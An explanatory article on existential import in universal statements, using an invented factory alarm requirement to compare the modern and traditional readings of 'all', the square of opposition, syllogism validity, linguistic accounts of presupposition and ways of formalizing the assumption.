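# Existential import when universal statements are formalized

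## What "all X are Y" means when there are no X

In logic, a universal statement has the form "all X are Y" or "every X is Y", and the X make up its subject class. Such a statement has existential import if it can be true only when its subject class has at least one member. Logicians have disagreed for centuries about whether universal statements have existential import. Standard modern notation follows the convention that they do not, so "all X are Y" is true when there are no X, although people who say it usually assume there are some.

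The difference matters when someone turns an ordinary sentence into a formula and then relies on the formula, for instance to check whether a machine meets its requirements. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language, now usually by a language model. The formula the model outputs for a sentence with "all" or "every" also determines whether the sentence counts as true when its subject class is empty.

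### One requirement on four nights

Consider an invented requirement for the control room of a factory: "Every alarm raised overnight is acknowledged within 60 seconds." The subject class is the alarms raised overnight. Four nights put the requirement to the test:

- Night A: three alarms go off, and the staff acknowledge all three in time.
- Night B: three alarms go off, and the staff acknowledge two of them in time.
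- Night C: the night is quiet and no alarm goes off.
- Night D: no alarm goes off, because someone has switched off the alarm unit.

The standard formula for the requirement is

∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a))

The universal quantifier ∀ is read "for every". The variable a ranges over a domain of quantification, meaning all the things under discussion. For the control room, this could be every event in the night's log, including door openings and temperature readings. Alarm(a) means that a is an alarm raised overnight, and Ack(a) means that the staff acknowledged a within 60 seconds. The arrow is the material conditional, read "if ... then". By definition, it is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

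A door opening is not an alarm, so the left part is false for it and the conditional is true, whatever the staff did about the door. An alarm that the staff acknowledged in time makes both parts true, and the conditional is true again. Only an alarm without a timely acknowledgement can make the whole formula false. The formula is therefore equivalent to

¬∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ ¬Ack(a))

where ¬ means "not", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". In words: there is no unacknowledged alarm.

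The formula is true on night A. It is false on night B because of the third alarm. On nights C and D there is no alarm, so there is no unacknowledged alarm and the formula is true. Logicians call a universal statement vacuously true when, as here, it holds only because its subject class is empty. The formula contains no symbol for the alarm unit, so it has the same value on the quiet night as on the night when the unit was off, although a supervisor would want to know that the unit was off.

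"No alarm raised overnight was acknowledged within 60 seconds" is also true on night C. Its formula is ∀a(Alarm(a) → ¬Ack(a)), and only an alarm that the staff did acknowledge in time could make it false. The two sentences are both true when there are no alarms, although they sound like opposites. Together they mean that there were no alarms, since any alarm would have to be both acknowledged and unacknowledged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* likewise notes that "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" are both true in contemporary logic. Programming languages commonly follow this convention too. Python's built-in function for testing whether every item of a list is true returns "true" for an empty list.

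### An empty class is not an empty domain

On night C the subject class is empty, but the domain is not, because the log still holds door openings and temperature readings. Classical logic allows an empty class, but Wapniarski (2026) points out in *Syllogistic Validity and Existential Assumptions* that first-order logic, the standard system with quantifiers over individual things, does not allow an empty domain. Franz and Picard (2026) adopt the same restriction for their own system in *On the Algebraic Structure of Lewis Carroll's Logic*, for the half-joking reason that "little – or rather too much – can be said" about an empty domain.

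In classical logic, ∀a Ack(a), "everything was acknowledged", implies ∃a Ack(a), "something was acknowledged", because the domain always contains at least one thing. But that thing may not be an alarm; it could be a door opening, for example. Inferring ∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ Ack(a)) from ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)) therefore requires the further premise that there is at least one alarm.

The choice of domain can hide this. Suppose an engineer lets the variable range over only last night's alarms and shortens the requirement to ∀a Ack(a). On nights A and B nothing changes. On night C the domain would be empty, which classical logic does not allow, so the engineer has assumed that there are alarms without writing it down.

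### From "all" to "some"

Traditional logic used four categorical forms to relate a subject class to a predicate: all, no, some, and some not. The modern formulas give these forms the following values on the four nights, where "acknowledged" means "acknowledged within 60 seconds".

| Form | Sentence | Formula | Night A | Night B | Nights C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Every alarm was acknowledged | ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)) | true | false | true |
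| No | No alarm was acknowledged | ∀a(Alarm(a) → ¬Ack(a)) | false | false | true |
| Some | Some alarm was acknowledged | ∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ Ack(a)) | true | true | false |
| Some not | Some alarm was not acknowledged | ∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ ¬Ack(a)) | false | true | false |

The square of opposition is a diagram with one form at each corner and lines showing the logical relations between them. "All" and "some not" are contradictories, as are "no" and "some", so exactly one of each pair is true. "All" and "no" are contraries, so they cannot both be true. "Some" and "some not" cannot both be false. "Some" follows from "all", and "some not" follows from "no", an inference traditionally called subalternation.

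*The Traditional Square of Opposition* (Parsons and Ciola, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2025) shows that the step from "all" to "some" follows from the other relations in the square. If "every alarm was acknowledged" is true, its contrary, "no alarm was acknowledged", is false, so the contradictory of that contrary, "some alarm was acknowledged", is true. With the modern formulas, the first step fails because the supposed contraries are both true on night C. Only the two pairs of contradictories still hold, as the last column of the table shows.

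The usual argument against the traditional square starts from an empty subject class. There was no alarm on night C, so "some alarm was acknowledged" is false. Its contradictory, "no alarm was acknowledged", is therefore true, and by subalternation "some alarm was not acknowledged" is true as well. But that last statement can't be true if there was no alarm.

The argument assumes that "some alarm was not acknowledged" can be true only if there is an alarm, but Parsons and Ciola find that logicians read the form differently for most of the square's history. Aristotle's own wording was "not every S is P". If "every alarm was acknowledged" has existential import, it is false on night C, so its contradictory, "not every alarm was acknowledged", is true. On this older reading, only affirmative sentences have existential import. On night C, "all" and "some" are therefore false, "no" and "not every"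 are true, and every relation in the square holds.

So consistency alone does not require the modern reading. Logicians defend it mainly because it is convenient: it lets them state a general law before knowing whether anything falls under it, and sometimes when they know that nothing does. Wu (1969), in *The Problem of Existential Import*, quotes an example from Cohen and Nagel's logic textbook: Newton's first law concerns bodies on which no force acts, but his law of gravitation implies that there are none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parsons and Ciola accept that the modern reading is convenient but note that this has no bearing on whether the older doctrine was coherent. They add that anyone who wants the old meaning of "every" can have it by conjoining a statement that there are some S.

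### Twenty-four valid forms or fifteen

The choice of reading also changes which arguments are valid. A categorical syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each in one of the four forms, and uses three terms. The middle term M occurs in both premises, and S and P are the subject and predicate of the conclusion. There are 64 ways to assign the four forms to the three sentences and four ways to arrange the terms in the premises, which makes 256 possible syllogisms. *A New Algorithmic Decision for Categorical Syllogisms via Caroll's Diagrams* (2018) gives the usual count of 24 valid syllogisms on the traditional reading, 15 of them valid unconditionally and 9 only if a certain term has members.

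All nine have two universal premises ("all" or "no") and a particular conclusion ("some" or "some not"). Their medieval names are Barbari, Celaront, Cesaro, Camestros, Darapti, Felapton, Bramantip, Camenos and Fesapo. Wapniarski shows that the other 15 avoid the difficulty in one of two ways. Five have a universal conclusion, which an empty class cannot make false. Ten have a particular premise, which already supplies the individual that the conclusion requires.

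Barbari runs: all M are P; all S are M; therefore some S are P. In the control room it might read:

1. Every alarm that reaches the duty engineer's phone is acknowledged within 60 seconds.
2. Every alarm raised overnight reaches the duty engineer's phone.
3. Therefore some alarm raised overnight is acknowledged within 60 seconds.

Suppose the only alarm in night C's 24 hours came at noon, reached the phone and was acknowledged in time. The first premise is true. Since no alarm went off overnight, the second is vacuously true and the conclusion is false. Barbari is therefore invalid with the modern formulas.

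The conclusion follows if we add the premise ∃xS(x), "there is an alarm raised overnight". Let n be one such alarm. By the second premise, n reached the phone, so by the first, the staff acknowledged it within 60 seconds. That makes n an overnight alarm with a timely acknowledgement, as the conclusion requires. Wapniarski tests the alternatives and finds that ∃xM(x) and ∃xP(x) do not make Barbari valid, even together. The alarm at noon illustrates this because it belongs to both M and P, yet no alarm went off overnight.

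Sometimes the missing premise is about a term other than S. Darapti (all M are P; all M are S; therefore some S are P) needs a member of M, because members of M are the only things that the two premises show to be both S and P. Wapniarski also entered Darapti into Isabelle/HOL, a program for building and checking formal proofs. Its search tool Quickcheck found counterexamples when he left out the extra premise and when he assumed that the wrong term had members.

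### From Aristotle to Russell

The count of 24 came later. Aristotle, who founded the theory in the fourth century BC, recognized 14 valid forms, according to notes hosted by the University of Washington, and two of them, Darapti and Felapton, need existential import. He left out Barbari and similar forms because their premises already support a stronger, universal conclusion, not because they need existential import. Leonhard Euler's list of 1761 had 19 forms. *Proofs of valid categorical syllogisms in one diagrammatic and two symbolic axiomatic* (2023) identifies the five he omitted as exactly those with a weakened conclusion.

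Medieval logicians did consider empty classes, despite the widespread belief that nobody did before the nineteenth century and Wu's claim that the Aristotelian tradition never raised the problem. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham held that an affirmative sentence is false if its subject stands for nothing, while a negative one has "two causes of truth", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Traditional Square of Opposition* quote him. On his account, "some alarm was not acknowledged" may be true because the staff missed an alarm or because there is no alarm. His contemporary John Buridan used empty terms to refute contraposition, the rule that turns "every S is P" into "every non-P is non-S". "Every man is a being" is true, but its contrapositive, "every non-being is a non-man", is false because it is an affirmative sentence whose subject stands for nothing.

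Later textbook writers were less careful. By the nineteenth century they taught the square together with contraposition. The combination is consistent only if every term has members and no term applies to everything, and Parsons and Ciola find that the writers seem not to have noticed this. The doctrine that modern logicians set out to correct was largely this late version.

The modern reading of "all" appeared in stages after George Boole's *Mathematical Analysis of Logic* (1847), which treated logic as an algebra of classes. Alonzo Church, a twentieth-century logician, found the reading implicit in Arthur Cayley's work of 1871 and explicit in Franz Brentano's of 1874. Brentano rewrote "all men are mortal" as "there is not an immortal man". The same step turns the alarm requirement into "there is no unacknowledged alarm".

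John Venn argued the case at length in 1881. As Wu recounts, Venn granted that people who say "all X is Y" generally imply that there are X, because they seldom talk about what they believe not to exist. But he found exceptions, such as an examiner's announcement that those who pass are lucky men, which leaves open whether anyone will pass. Venn also saw that if existential import were combined with contraposition, nobody could safely assert "all X is Y" without first making sure that there were also things outside both classes. He therefore read the sentence as denying that anything is X without being Y. His diagrams of overlapping circles represent "all X is Y" by shading the part of X outside Y, which marks that part as empty. The rest of the X circle stays blank and may or may not have anything in it.

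Gottlob Frege's *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script") of 1879 had meanwhile introduced quantifiers and variables, which the formula for the alarm requirement uses. The dispute resumed in 1905, when Hugh MacColl objected in the journal *Mind* that the Boolean view absurdly makes "every X is existent" true when X is the non-existent. Bertrand Russell answered that MacColl had confused two meanings of "exist". In ordinary life the word applies to individuals, while in symbolic logic a class exists if it has at least one member. An empty class is still a class, and one can quantify over its members without contradiction because it has no members that could produce one. John Neville Keynes, who compared the rival conventions in a textbook of the same period, sided with Venn but considered the question partly a matter of convention, to be settled by ordinary usage and the logician's purposes.

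## Why speakers assume that the class has members

If the choice of reading depends partly on ordinary usage, as Keynes thought, we need to know how people use such sentences. Suppose that on the morning after night C, the quiet night, the night supervisor tells his colleague on the day shift, "Every alarm raised last night was acknowledged within 60 seconds." She will assume that there were alarms. If she opens the log and finds none, she will feel misled, although the standard formula is true. Philosophers and linguists have explained her assumption in three ways, and they disagree about whether the supervisor told her something false.

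### Three accounts

On the assertion account, the night supervisor asserted both that there were alarms and that the staff acknowledged each of them in time. There were no alarms on night C, so his statement is false. This is the older reading of "all", on which every relation in the square of opposition holds.

On the presupposition account, the speaker takes the existence of alarms for granted. A presupposition normally remains when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. "The staff have stopped ignoring alarms" presupposes that they used to ignore them, and so do the denial "The staff have not stopped ignoring alarms" and the question "Have the staff stopped ignoring alarms?"

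The best-known defender of this account is the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) compares the words of ordinary language with the symbols of formal logic. The encyclopedia article *Strawson, Peter Frederick (1919–)* illustrates his view with the sentence "all John's children are asleep". On his view, if John has no children, the question of whether the sentence is true does not arise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had taken a similar position in 1951. On their view, what the night supervisor said about night C is neither true nor false.

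Strawson also used this account to defend the traditional square. In a passage from his earlier article "On Referring" that Wu quotes, he claims that all the traditional laws hold together if the question of truth arises only when the subject class has members. In the alarm example, there were alarms on nights A and B, and the truth values of the four forms on those nights satisfy every relation in the square. On night C, when there were no alarms, none of the four forms has a truth value, so that night is no longer a counterexample.

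On the inference account, the standard formula captures everything the night supervisor literally said. His statement was true but misleading. This account builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers expect speakers to follow certain maxims, one of which is to be as informative as the conversation requires. What hearers infer from that expectation is called an implicature. Spychalska (2009), in *Scalar Implicatures and Existential Import*, gives the example "Some girls wore skirts", which suggests that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all did should have said so. The same reasoning applies to the alarms:

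1. With the standard formula, "there were no alarms" implies "every alarm was acknowledged", but not the other way round. "There were no alarms" is therefore more informative.
2. A cooperative speaker who believed that there were no alarms would have said so.
3. The night supervisor did not say so. His colleague infers that he does not believe it.
4. He was there all night and must know whether there were alarms. She concludes that there were.

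The linguists Dorit Abusch and Mats Rooth have proposed an explanation of this kind for sentences about empty classes.

The accounts also differ about what happens on night C when someone denies the sentence:

| Account | "Every alarm was acknowledged" | "Not every alarm was acknowledged" |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | false | true |
| Presupposition | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
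| Inference | true but misleading | false |

### Denial, question, "if" and cancellation

Linguists have standard tests for telling assertions, presuppositions and implicatures apart. They put the sentence in a different setting and check whether the assumption is still there.

The first setting is a denial. If the day supervisor objects, "No, not every alarm was acknowledged", she still assumes that there were alarms. This counts against the assertion account, on which her objection would be true if there had been no alarms that night. The presupposition and inference accounts both predict her assumption, so it does not help decide between them. The inference account predicts it because, with the standard formulas, "not every alarm was acknowledged" is equivalent to "some alarm was not acknowledged", which can only be true if there was an alarm.

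Hearers also tend to infer "some" from "not all", so if they are told that not all alarms were acknowledged, they will usually presume that some were. Amiraz argues in *Not all scalar inferences are alike* that the source of this inference varies, and that in certain constructions that emphasize part of the sentence, it is a presupposition of existence rather than an implicature. So when hearers clearly infer that there were alarms from such a denial, that alone doesn't tell us which account is right.

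Survival under denial is also an awkward way to define presupposition. On this definition, a sentence S presupposes P whenever both S and not-S imply P. In classical logic either S or not-S is true, so P would have to be true in every case. "There was an alarm" is not true in every case, so no classical sentence could presuppose it. Malinowski (2004), in *Strawsonian Presuppositions and Logical Entailment*, proves more generally that under virtually every relation of logical consequence, a sentence can presuppose only tautologies in this sense.

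Questions give a somewhat clearer result. If the day supervisor asks "Was every alarm acknowledged in time?", the natural answer after night C is "There weren't any." On the assertion account the correct answer is "no", but that would send her looking for a missed alarm. On the inference account "yes" is true, though misleading. "There weren't any" sets the question aside instead of answering it, as we would expect on the presupposition account. But the inference account can also explain the reply, because a cooperative person would give the more informative answer.

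The results for "if" are mixed. A person who says "If every alarm last night was acknowledged in time, the shift gets its bonus" still seems to assume that there were alarms, although nobody asserts what stands in an "if" clause. That favours the presupposition account. But the accounts differ on whether the shift gets its bonus after night C, which had no alarms. On the assertion account it does not, because the condition is false. On the inference account it does, and on the presupposition account the promise does not cover the case. The shift and the payroll office could easily disagree about this without either misusing English. If the promise applies to every night of the year, the assumption disappears, since nobody would take the promise to mean that there will be an alarm every night.

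Cancellation is the biggest problem for the inference account. Speakers can take back an implicature without contradicting themselves, as in "Some alarms were acknowledged; in fact, all of them were." But "Every alarm was acknowledged; in fact, there were none" sounds like a contradiction or a joke. A defender of the inference account can't explain this by saying that the second half makes the first pointless, because "all of them were" makes "some alarms were acknowledged" equally pointless, and that example sounds fine.

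The assertion and presupposition accounts both predict the clash, but the presupposition account better explains why "Every alarm was acknowledged, if there were any" is acceptable. It would be strange for a speaker to withdraw half of an assertion so casually. According to Wu, Venn thought we silently add "if any such there be" to sentences like the examiner's announcement.

Another argument against the assertion account uses two quantifiers. "On every night last week, the staff acknowledged every alarm" does not seem false when we learn that two of the nights had no alarms. On the assertion account it should, because it would require at least one alarm each night. However, "On every night last week, the staff acknowledged most of the alarms" does not seem false in that case either, even though "most of the alarms" does require alarms. Perhaps listeners ignore the nights without alarms,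 whether the speaker says "every" or "most."

### What people say about empty classes

The assertion account does badly on most of these tests. It does much better when researchers ask people directly whether such sentences are true.

In an online survey, 54 English speakers living in the United States marked sentences as "true", "false" or "can't say". Each person judged 24 test sentences, eight of which were about empty classes. For sentences like "Every American king lives in New York", 66% of the answers were "false" and 31% "can't say". Only about 3% were "true", the answer that the standard formula gives.

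The pattern was different for sentences with "no", such as "No American king lives in New York". The share of "can't say" answers was similar, at 28%, but only 16% of the answers were "false" and more than half were "true". This difference is hard to explain on the inference account. With the standard formulas, "there are no American kings" implies both kinds of sentence, so a speaker who used either would withhold the same information, and both should seem equally misleading.

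The answer "false" fits the assertion account, but people may have had other reasons for choosing it. Some may have imagined that there were American kings and supposed that a few of them would live elsewhere. Others may have reasoned that a search of New York would turn up no kings. In a second group of 48 people, 55% of the answers to the same "every" sentences were "can't say" and 43% were "false". The split between these two answers evidently varies, but both groups almost never chose "true".

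The second group also judged sentences like "Not every American king lives in New York". These are true on the assertion account, but only 19% of the answers were "true". Another 15% were "false", and the remaining two thirds were "can't say", which fits the presupposition account better. Such sentences suggest that some American kings live in New York, which may have discouraged people from answering "true".

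All these sentences appeared without context, and a supervisor looking at the log of night C might judge them differently. The contrast between "every" and "no" is still relevant to writing requirements. "Every alarm was acknowledged" and "no alarm went unacknowledged" have equivalent formulas, but after a night without alarms, readers may well accept the second and object to the first.

Díaz-Gómez (2022), in *Scalar Implicatures and Presupposition of Existence*, looked at whether it matters if the members of an empty class are imaginable or impossible. Twenty-five undergraduates who spoke Colombian Spanish rated the acceptability of 48 sentences from 1 to 7. The sentences were about things that exist ("All red roses are flowers"), things that do not exist but are easy to imagine ("All Colombian princes come from Latin America"), or things that are impossible ("All four-sided triangles are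 polygons"). Half the sentences used "some" instead of "all".

The students gave high ratings to "all" sentences about existing things, middling ratings to those about Colombian princes, and the lowest ratings to those about impossible triangles, with averages between 2 and 3. Díaz-Gómez concludes that readers assume a thing exists as long as they can conceive of it. Under the modern formulas, "all Colombian princes come from Latin America" is true and the version with "some" is false, but the students rated the two similarly.

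The sample was small, and the article reports average ratings without significance tests. The choice of sentences also limits what we can conclude about night C. Anyone from Colombia is from Latin America, so a reader can agree without wondering whether Colombia has princes. The American answers show the same effect. The people who almost never called "Every American king lives in New York" true called sentences like "Every American king is an American king" true 68% of the time. The claim about night C is different, because being an alarm does not imply being acknowledged within 60 seconds.

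### Do people infer "some" from "all"?

Another test for existential import is subalternation, the step from "all" to "some". If people take "all X are Y" to imply that there are X, they should also accept that some X are Y. Spychalska tested this in Polish, using invented nouns such as "mermogliny" for things that do not exist.

In her first experiment, participants read twelve sentences and wrote down whatever they thought followed from each. The 25 people who read about invented things (and, in one example, the present queen of Poland) derived "some" from "all" 52% of the time. The 24 people who read about ordinary things did so 25% of the time. If people needed to be sure that a class has members before they inferred "some", we would expect the opposite. But the two groups were not comparable, because most people in the first were philosophy students with some training in logic, while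 the second consisted of library science students with little or none.

Her second experiment asked participants to judge conclusions that she supplied. For instance, after reading that all mermogliny are pink, they answered yes or no to whether they could say on that basis that some mermogliny are pink. The 48 people in this group said yes only 39% of the time. They seem to agree with modern logicians, who consider the inference invalid.

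Spychalska does not think so, and her other results support her. A separate group of 49 people accepted the step from "most" to "some" only 56% of the time, although it is valid without any further assumption, since "most X are Y" is false when there are no X. The group of 48 accepted the step from "some are" to "some are not", which is invalid in modern logic, 93% of the time. These participants evidently read "some" as "some but not all", and on that reading "some" does not follow from "all" even if mermogliny exist.

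A test with pictures of black and white dots supports the same conclusion. When all the dots were black, participants did not write "some dots are black", although they could see the dots. Syllogisms gave similar results. Given the premises of Barbari and two similar pairs, 26 people who read about ordinary things drew the universal conclusion 99% of the time and never the one with "some". The 24 people who read about invented things drew the universal conclusion 83% of the time and the one with "some" about 1% of the time.

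A refusal to infer "some" from "all" is therefore poor evidence that people accept vacuous truth. It would be better to ask them whether "there are mermogliny" follows from "all mermogliny are pink".

### Warnings, rules and laws of nature

Speakers sometimes use a universal statement without assuming that the class has members. The stock example is the notice "All trespassers will be prosecuted." The landowner hopes that it will keep people out. If nobody ever trespasses, the notice has worked, and no one would call it false or misleading.

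The inference account readily explains why the notice does not lead us to assume that there will be trespassers. The day supervisor could conclude that there had been alarms because her colleague must have known whether there were any. A landowner does not know who will come, so we can't infer anything from the fact that the notice does not read "There will be no trespassers." The same applies to most rules, because they are written before the events they cover. The presupposition account requires some further reason why the assumption is missing from the notice.

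Scientific laws often describe things that do not exist. Besides Newton's first law, Cohen and Nagel's textbook mentions the principle of the lever, which describes what a perfectly rigid lever would do without implying that one exists. Wu also cites Venn's example, "Perfectly conscientious men think but little of law and rule." One can agree with it without believing that such men exist.

The standard formula does not require perfectly rigid levers to exist, but it does not capture the law either. A physicist wants to know what such a lever would do if there were one. If there are none, the formula is true, but so is the formula for "no perfectly rigid lever obeys the principle." Wu credits the philosopher Arthur Pap with observing that Boolean algebra is as useless here as Aristotle's logic.

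The alarm requirement can also have this kind of meaning. A manager who reads it as a rule wants to know whether the staff would have acknowledged an alarm in time if one had gone off. After night C she may have good reason to think they would have, but after night D she learns only that the unit was off and could not have raised an alarm.

People seem to distinguish general truths from reports of particular facts. In another survey, 40 English speakers judged sentences like "Every American king is royal", which follow more or less from what the words mean, and sentences about where actual American kings live or what they do. They answered "true" 47% of the time for the first kind and 2% for the second. Only the second kind contained words like "actual" and "real-life", which may account for part of the gap.

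### "All the", "every" and "any"

The choice of quantifier gives some indication of whether a speaker assumes that there are members. Compare three reports about last night:

- All the alarms that went off were acknowledged.
- Every alarm that went off was acknowledged.
- Any alarm that went off was acknowledged.

The assumption is strongest in "all the alarms", because "the" refers to particular alarms that the listener should be able to identify. Adding "the" to the landowner's notice, to make "All the trespassers will be prosecuted", turns it from a warning into news about people who have already been caught.

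"Any" leaves it open whether there were alarms. The third report means roughly "if an alarm went off, it was acknowledged", and a supervisor might choose it because he has not checked the log. "Any" is most natural in rules and offers. In a plain report of past events it needs a phrase like "that went off", and "Any alarm was acknowledged" is barely acceptable English. "Whoever" is similar to "any". "Whoever hears an alarm must press the button" does not suggest that someone will hear one.

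Listeners will usually assume that there were alarms when "every alarm" appears in a report about last night, but not when it appears in a standing rule. Similarly, "all alarms", without "the", suits a general rule but can also appear in a report. These are only tendencies, and "any" can be used for a class that everybody knows has members, as in "Any nurse on this ward can open the cabinet."

### Requirements contain both kinds of sentence

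A specification for the factory might include these three requirements:

1. Every smoke detector reports to the control panel once a minute.
2. Every person who enters the robot cage triggers an emergency stop.
3. Every alarm raised overnight is acknowledged within 60 seconds.

All three begin with "every", and their standard formulas have the same form, but an empty class has different consequences. If the building has no smoke detectors, the first requirement is vacuously true despite a serious safety problem. The second is also vacuously true if nobody enters the robot cage, but in that case nothing is wrong.

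The wording "all the smoke detectors" and "any person who enters" would have given readers a hint about whether each class was assumed to have members, but authors do not always choose their words so carefully, and the hint would not be conclusive. Readers can tell the first two requirements apart because they know that a factory should have smoke detectors and should not have people in its robot cage.

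Whether the third requirement implies that alarms went off depends on how people use it. In a contract it is a rule for the staff, and a night without alarms does not break it. On a form that the supervisor signs each morning, the same words report on one particular night, and a reader will take a tick beside them to mean that alarms went off and the staff dealt with them. The person or program that formalizes the sentence has to know which use its author intended in order to choose the right formula, and the grammar does not show this.

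## Ways to write the assumption into a formula

Suppose the manager decides that the sentence on the morning form is a report, so that whoever signs "Every alarm raised overnight was acknowledged within 60 seconds" also vouches that there were alarms. An engineer turning the sentence into a formula can add this assumption as a further condition, give the formula a truth value only if the assumption holds, or build the assumption into the language he writes in. Otherwise he is left with the standard formula, which omits the assumption.

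### Four encodings

The standard formula is the plain conditional, ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)). To make the assumption part of what the supervisor asserts, the engineer adds a non-emptiness clause, a condition that the subject class has at least one member:

∃a Alarm(a) ∧ ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a))

For the presupposition account he needs a new quantifier, which takes the subject class separately:

[every a: Alarm(a)] Ack(a)

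This formula is true if there were alarms and the staff acknowledged all of them in time, false if they missed at least one, and undefined if there were no alarms. It turns Strawson's view into a rule for computing values. The three encodings differ only when there are no alarms:

| Encoding | Formula | Night A | Night B | Night C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional | ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)) | true | false | true |
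| Conjoined clause | ∃a Alarm(a) ∧ ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)) | true | false | false |
| Three-valued quantifier | [every a: Alarm(a)] Ack(a) | true | false | undefined |

Night D has the same values as night C in every row.

The engineer also needs a rule for combining "undefined" with other values. On night C, the first part of "Every alarm was acknowledged and the doors were locked" is undefined. Under the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, a conjunction is false if either part is false, so the sentence is false if the doors were unlocked and undefined if they were locked. Under the weak Kleene rules, a conjunction is undefined if either part is undefined, so the sentence is undefined whether or not the doors were locked.

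The fourth encoding uses a sorted logic. Each variable belongs to a sort, which corresponds roughly to a common noun, and ranges only over things of that sort. If s is a variable for overnight alarms, the requirement becomes ∀s Ack(s). If every sort must have a member, ∀s Ack(s) implies ∃s Ack(s), and the thing acknowledged must be an alarm and not a door opening.

Corcoran and Masoud (2014), in *Existential Import Today*, note that Aristotle's logic resembles many-sorted logic in this respect. They credit Smiley and Parry, writing in the 1960s, with showing that many-sorted logic can represent the syllogisms faithfully. "Every S is a P" becomes ∀s∃p(s = p), meaning that each s is identical to some p. This implies ∃s∃p(s = p), "some S is a P". Pavlović and Gratzl, in *Free Logic and the Quantified Argument Calculus*, describe a related system called Quarc. Its one-place predicates are never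 empty, so universal formulas entail the corresponding particular ones.

The sorted formula has no row in the table because a night without alarms is not a possible interpretation of it. If alarms are a sort, "there was no alarm" is a contradiction, so the engineer would have to know in advance that there will be some. With the three-valued quantifier, he can still write ¬∃a Alarm(a), which is true on night C. Proof programs, which usually call sorts types, differ on whether a type can be empty. Isabelle/HOL requires every type to have a member and Lean does not, so a typed "for every alarm" carries the assumption in Isabelle/HOL but not in Lean.

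### Negation and scope

Adding the clause also changes what follows from the sentence and what its denial means. The negation of the conjoined formula is equivalent to

¬∃a Alarm(a) ∨ ∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ ¬Ack(a))

where ∨ means "or". In words: either there was no alarm or the staff missed one. "Not every alarm was acknowledged" is therefore true on night C, although few of the English speakers in the survey accepted sentences of this kind. A program that pages the duty engineer whenever the requirement is false would page him after every quiet night.

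He might avoid this by keeping the clause outside the negation, as in ∃a Alarm(a) ∧ ¬∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)). This simplifies to ∃a(Alarm(a) ∧ ¬Ack(a)), the usual formula for "not every", which is false on night C. The conjoined formula for "every" is also false on night C, so the two sentences are no longer contradictories. Chatti and Schang (2013), in *The Cube, the Square and the Problem of Existential Import*, make this point about Parsons's defence of the older reading, on which only affirmative sentences have existential import. The defence works only if "not every S is P" negates the whole conjunction, and they complain that an early version did not give the formula. With the three-valued quantifier, "every" and "not every" are both undefined on night C.

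### Subclasses, contraposition and nesting

With the plain conditional, "the staff acknowledged every alarm" implies "the staff acknowledged every fire alarm." This inference fails if both sentences include a non-emptiness clause. If the staff acknowledged three burglar alarms on a night with no fire alarm, the first sentence is true but the second is false, because it requires a fire alarm. So if a manager splits the requirement by type of alarm or hour of the night, meeting the original requirement no longer guarantees meeting each part. Meeting the requirement for every type, including the clause, still guarantees meeting it for all alarms.

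Contraposition fails too. With the plain conditional, "every alarm was acknowledged" is equivalent to "everything that was not acknowledged was something other than an alarm". With the clause, the original requires an alarm, while the contrapositive requires an unacknowledged event. If there were no alarms on night C, but somebody opened a door and nobody acknowledged it, the contrapositive is true and the original is false. If the log for a night contains only alarms, all of them acknowledged, the original is true and the contrapositive is false because there is no unacknowledged event.

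Sentences with "no" have a similar problem. "No alarm was a test" normally implies "no test was an alarm". But if each sentence also asserts that its subject exists, the first can be true on a night without tests, while the second is false. According to Chatti and Schang, a "no" sentence with existential import supports only a weaker conclusion. From "every table is not-round" we can infer that some not-round things are tables. They also report Smiley's objection to Strawson's view. If there are no tests, the same step leads from a true sentence to one without a truth value, so the three-valued quantifier has this problem too.

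The position of the clause matters when one quantifier is inside another. "Every operator acknowledges every alarm assigned to them" has the plain formula

∀o(Operator(o) → ∀a(Assigned(a, o) → Acks(o, a)))

If the engineer adds a clause to the inner quantifier, he gets

∀o(Operator(o) → (∃a Assigned(a, o) ∧ ∀a(Assigned(a, o) → Acks(o, a))))

This formula is true only if every operator receives an alarm. Suppose five operators are on duty on night A and each of the three alarms goes to one operator. At least two operators receive none, so the formula is false even though nobody missed an alarm. If the author only meant that there was some alarm for somebody to acknowledge, the clause ∃o∃a(Operator(o) ∧ Assigned(a, o)) belongs at the front of the plain formula.

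With the three-valued quantifier, the inner sentence is undefined for the operators without alarms. The whole sentence is then undefined on night A under the strong Kleene rules, because a universal statement works like a long conjunction. The whole sentence would be true only if the outer quantifier skipped those operators, as listeners perhaps skip the nights without alarms in "on every night last week, the staff acknowledged every alarm".

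### "Whenever p, then q"

Requirements for machines often have the form "whenever p, then q", where p is the trigger. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time, writes this as G(p → q). G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment from now on". The version with a non-emptiness clause is

G(p → q) ∧ F p

or "whenever p, then q, and p happens at least once". For the control room, let p be "an alarm goes off" and q "the staff acknowledge it within the next 60 seconds".

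Temporal logic usually treats a run of a system as endless, but an observer sees only a finite part of it. A finite run refutes a formula if no continuation could make the formula true. For example, an alarm followed by 60 seconds without an acknowledgement refutes G(p → q).

F p is false only on an endless run without an alarm, so no finite run can refute it. If there has been no alarm by 3 a.m., one may still go off at 3:01. Any silent run can continue with an alarm that the staff acknowledge promptly, which would make the conjunction true. An ignored alarm refutes the conjunction, but it also refutes G(p → q) alone. Adding F p therefore doesn't change which finite runs refute the formula.

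Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation shows up within a finite run, and a liveness property if every finite run can still go on to satisfy it. G(p → q), with its 60-second limit, is a safety property, and F p is a liveness property. For a silent night to count as a failure, the formula needs a deadline, such as "p happens at least once before 6 a.m." That clause becomes false at 6 a.m. if no alarm has gone off, just as the conjoined clause is false on night C.

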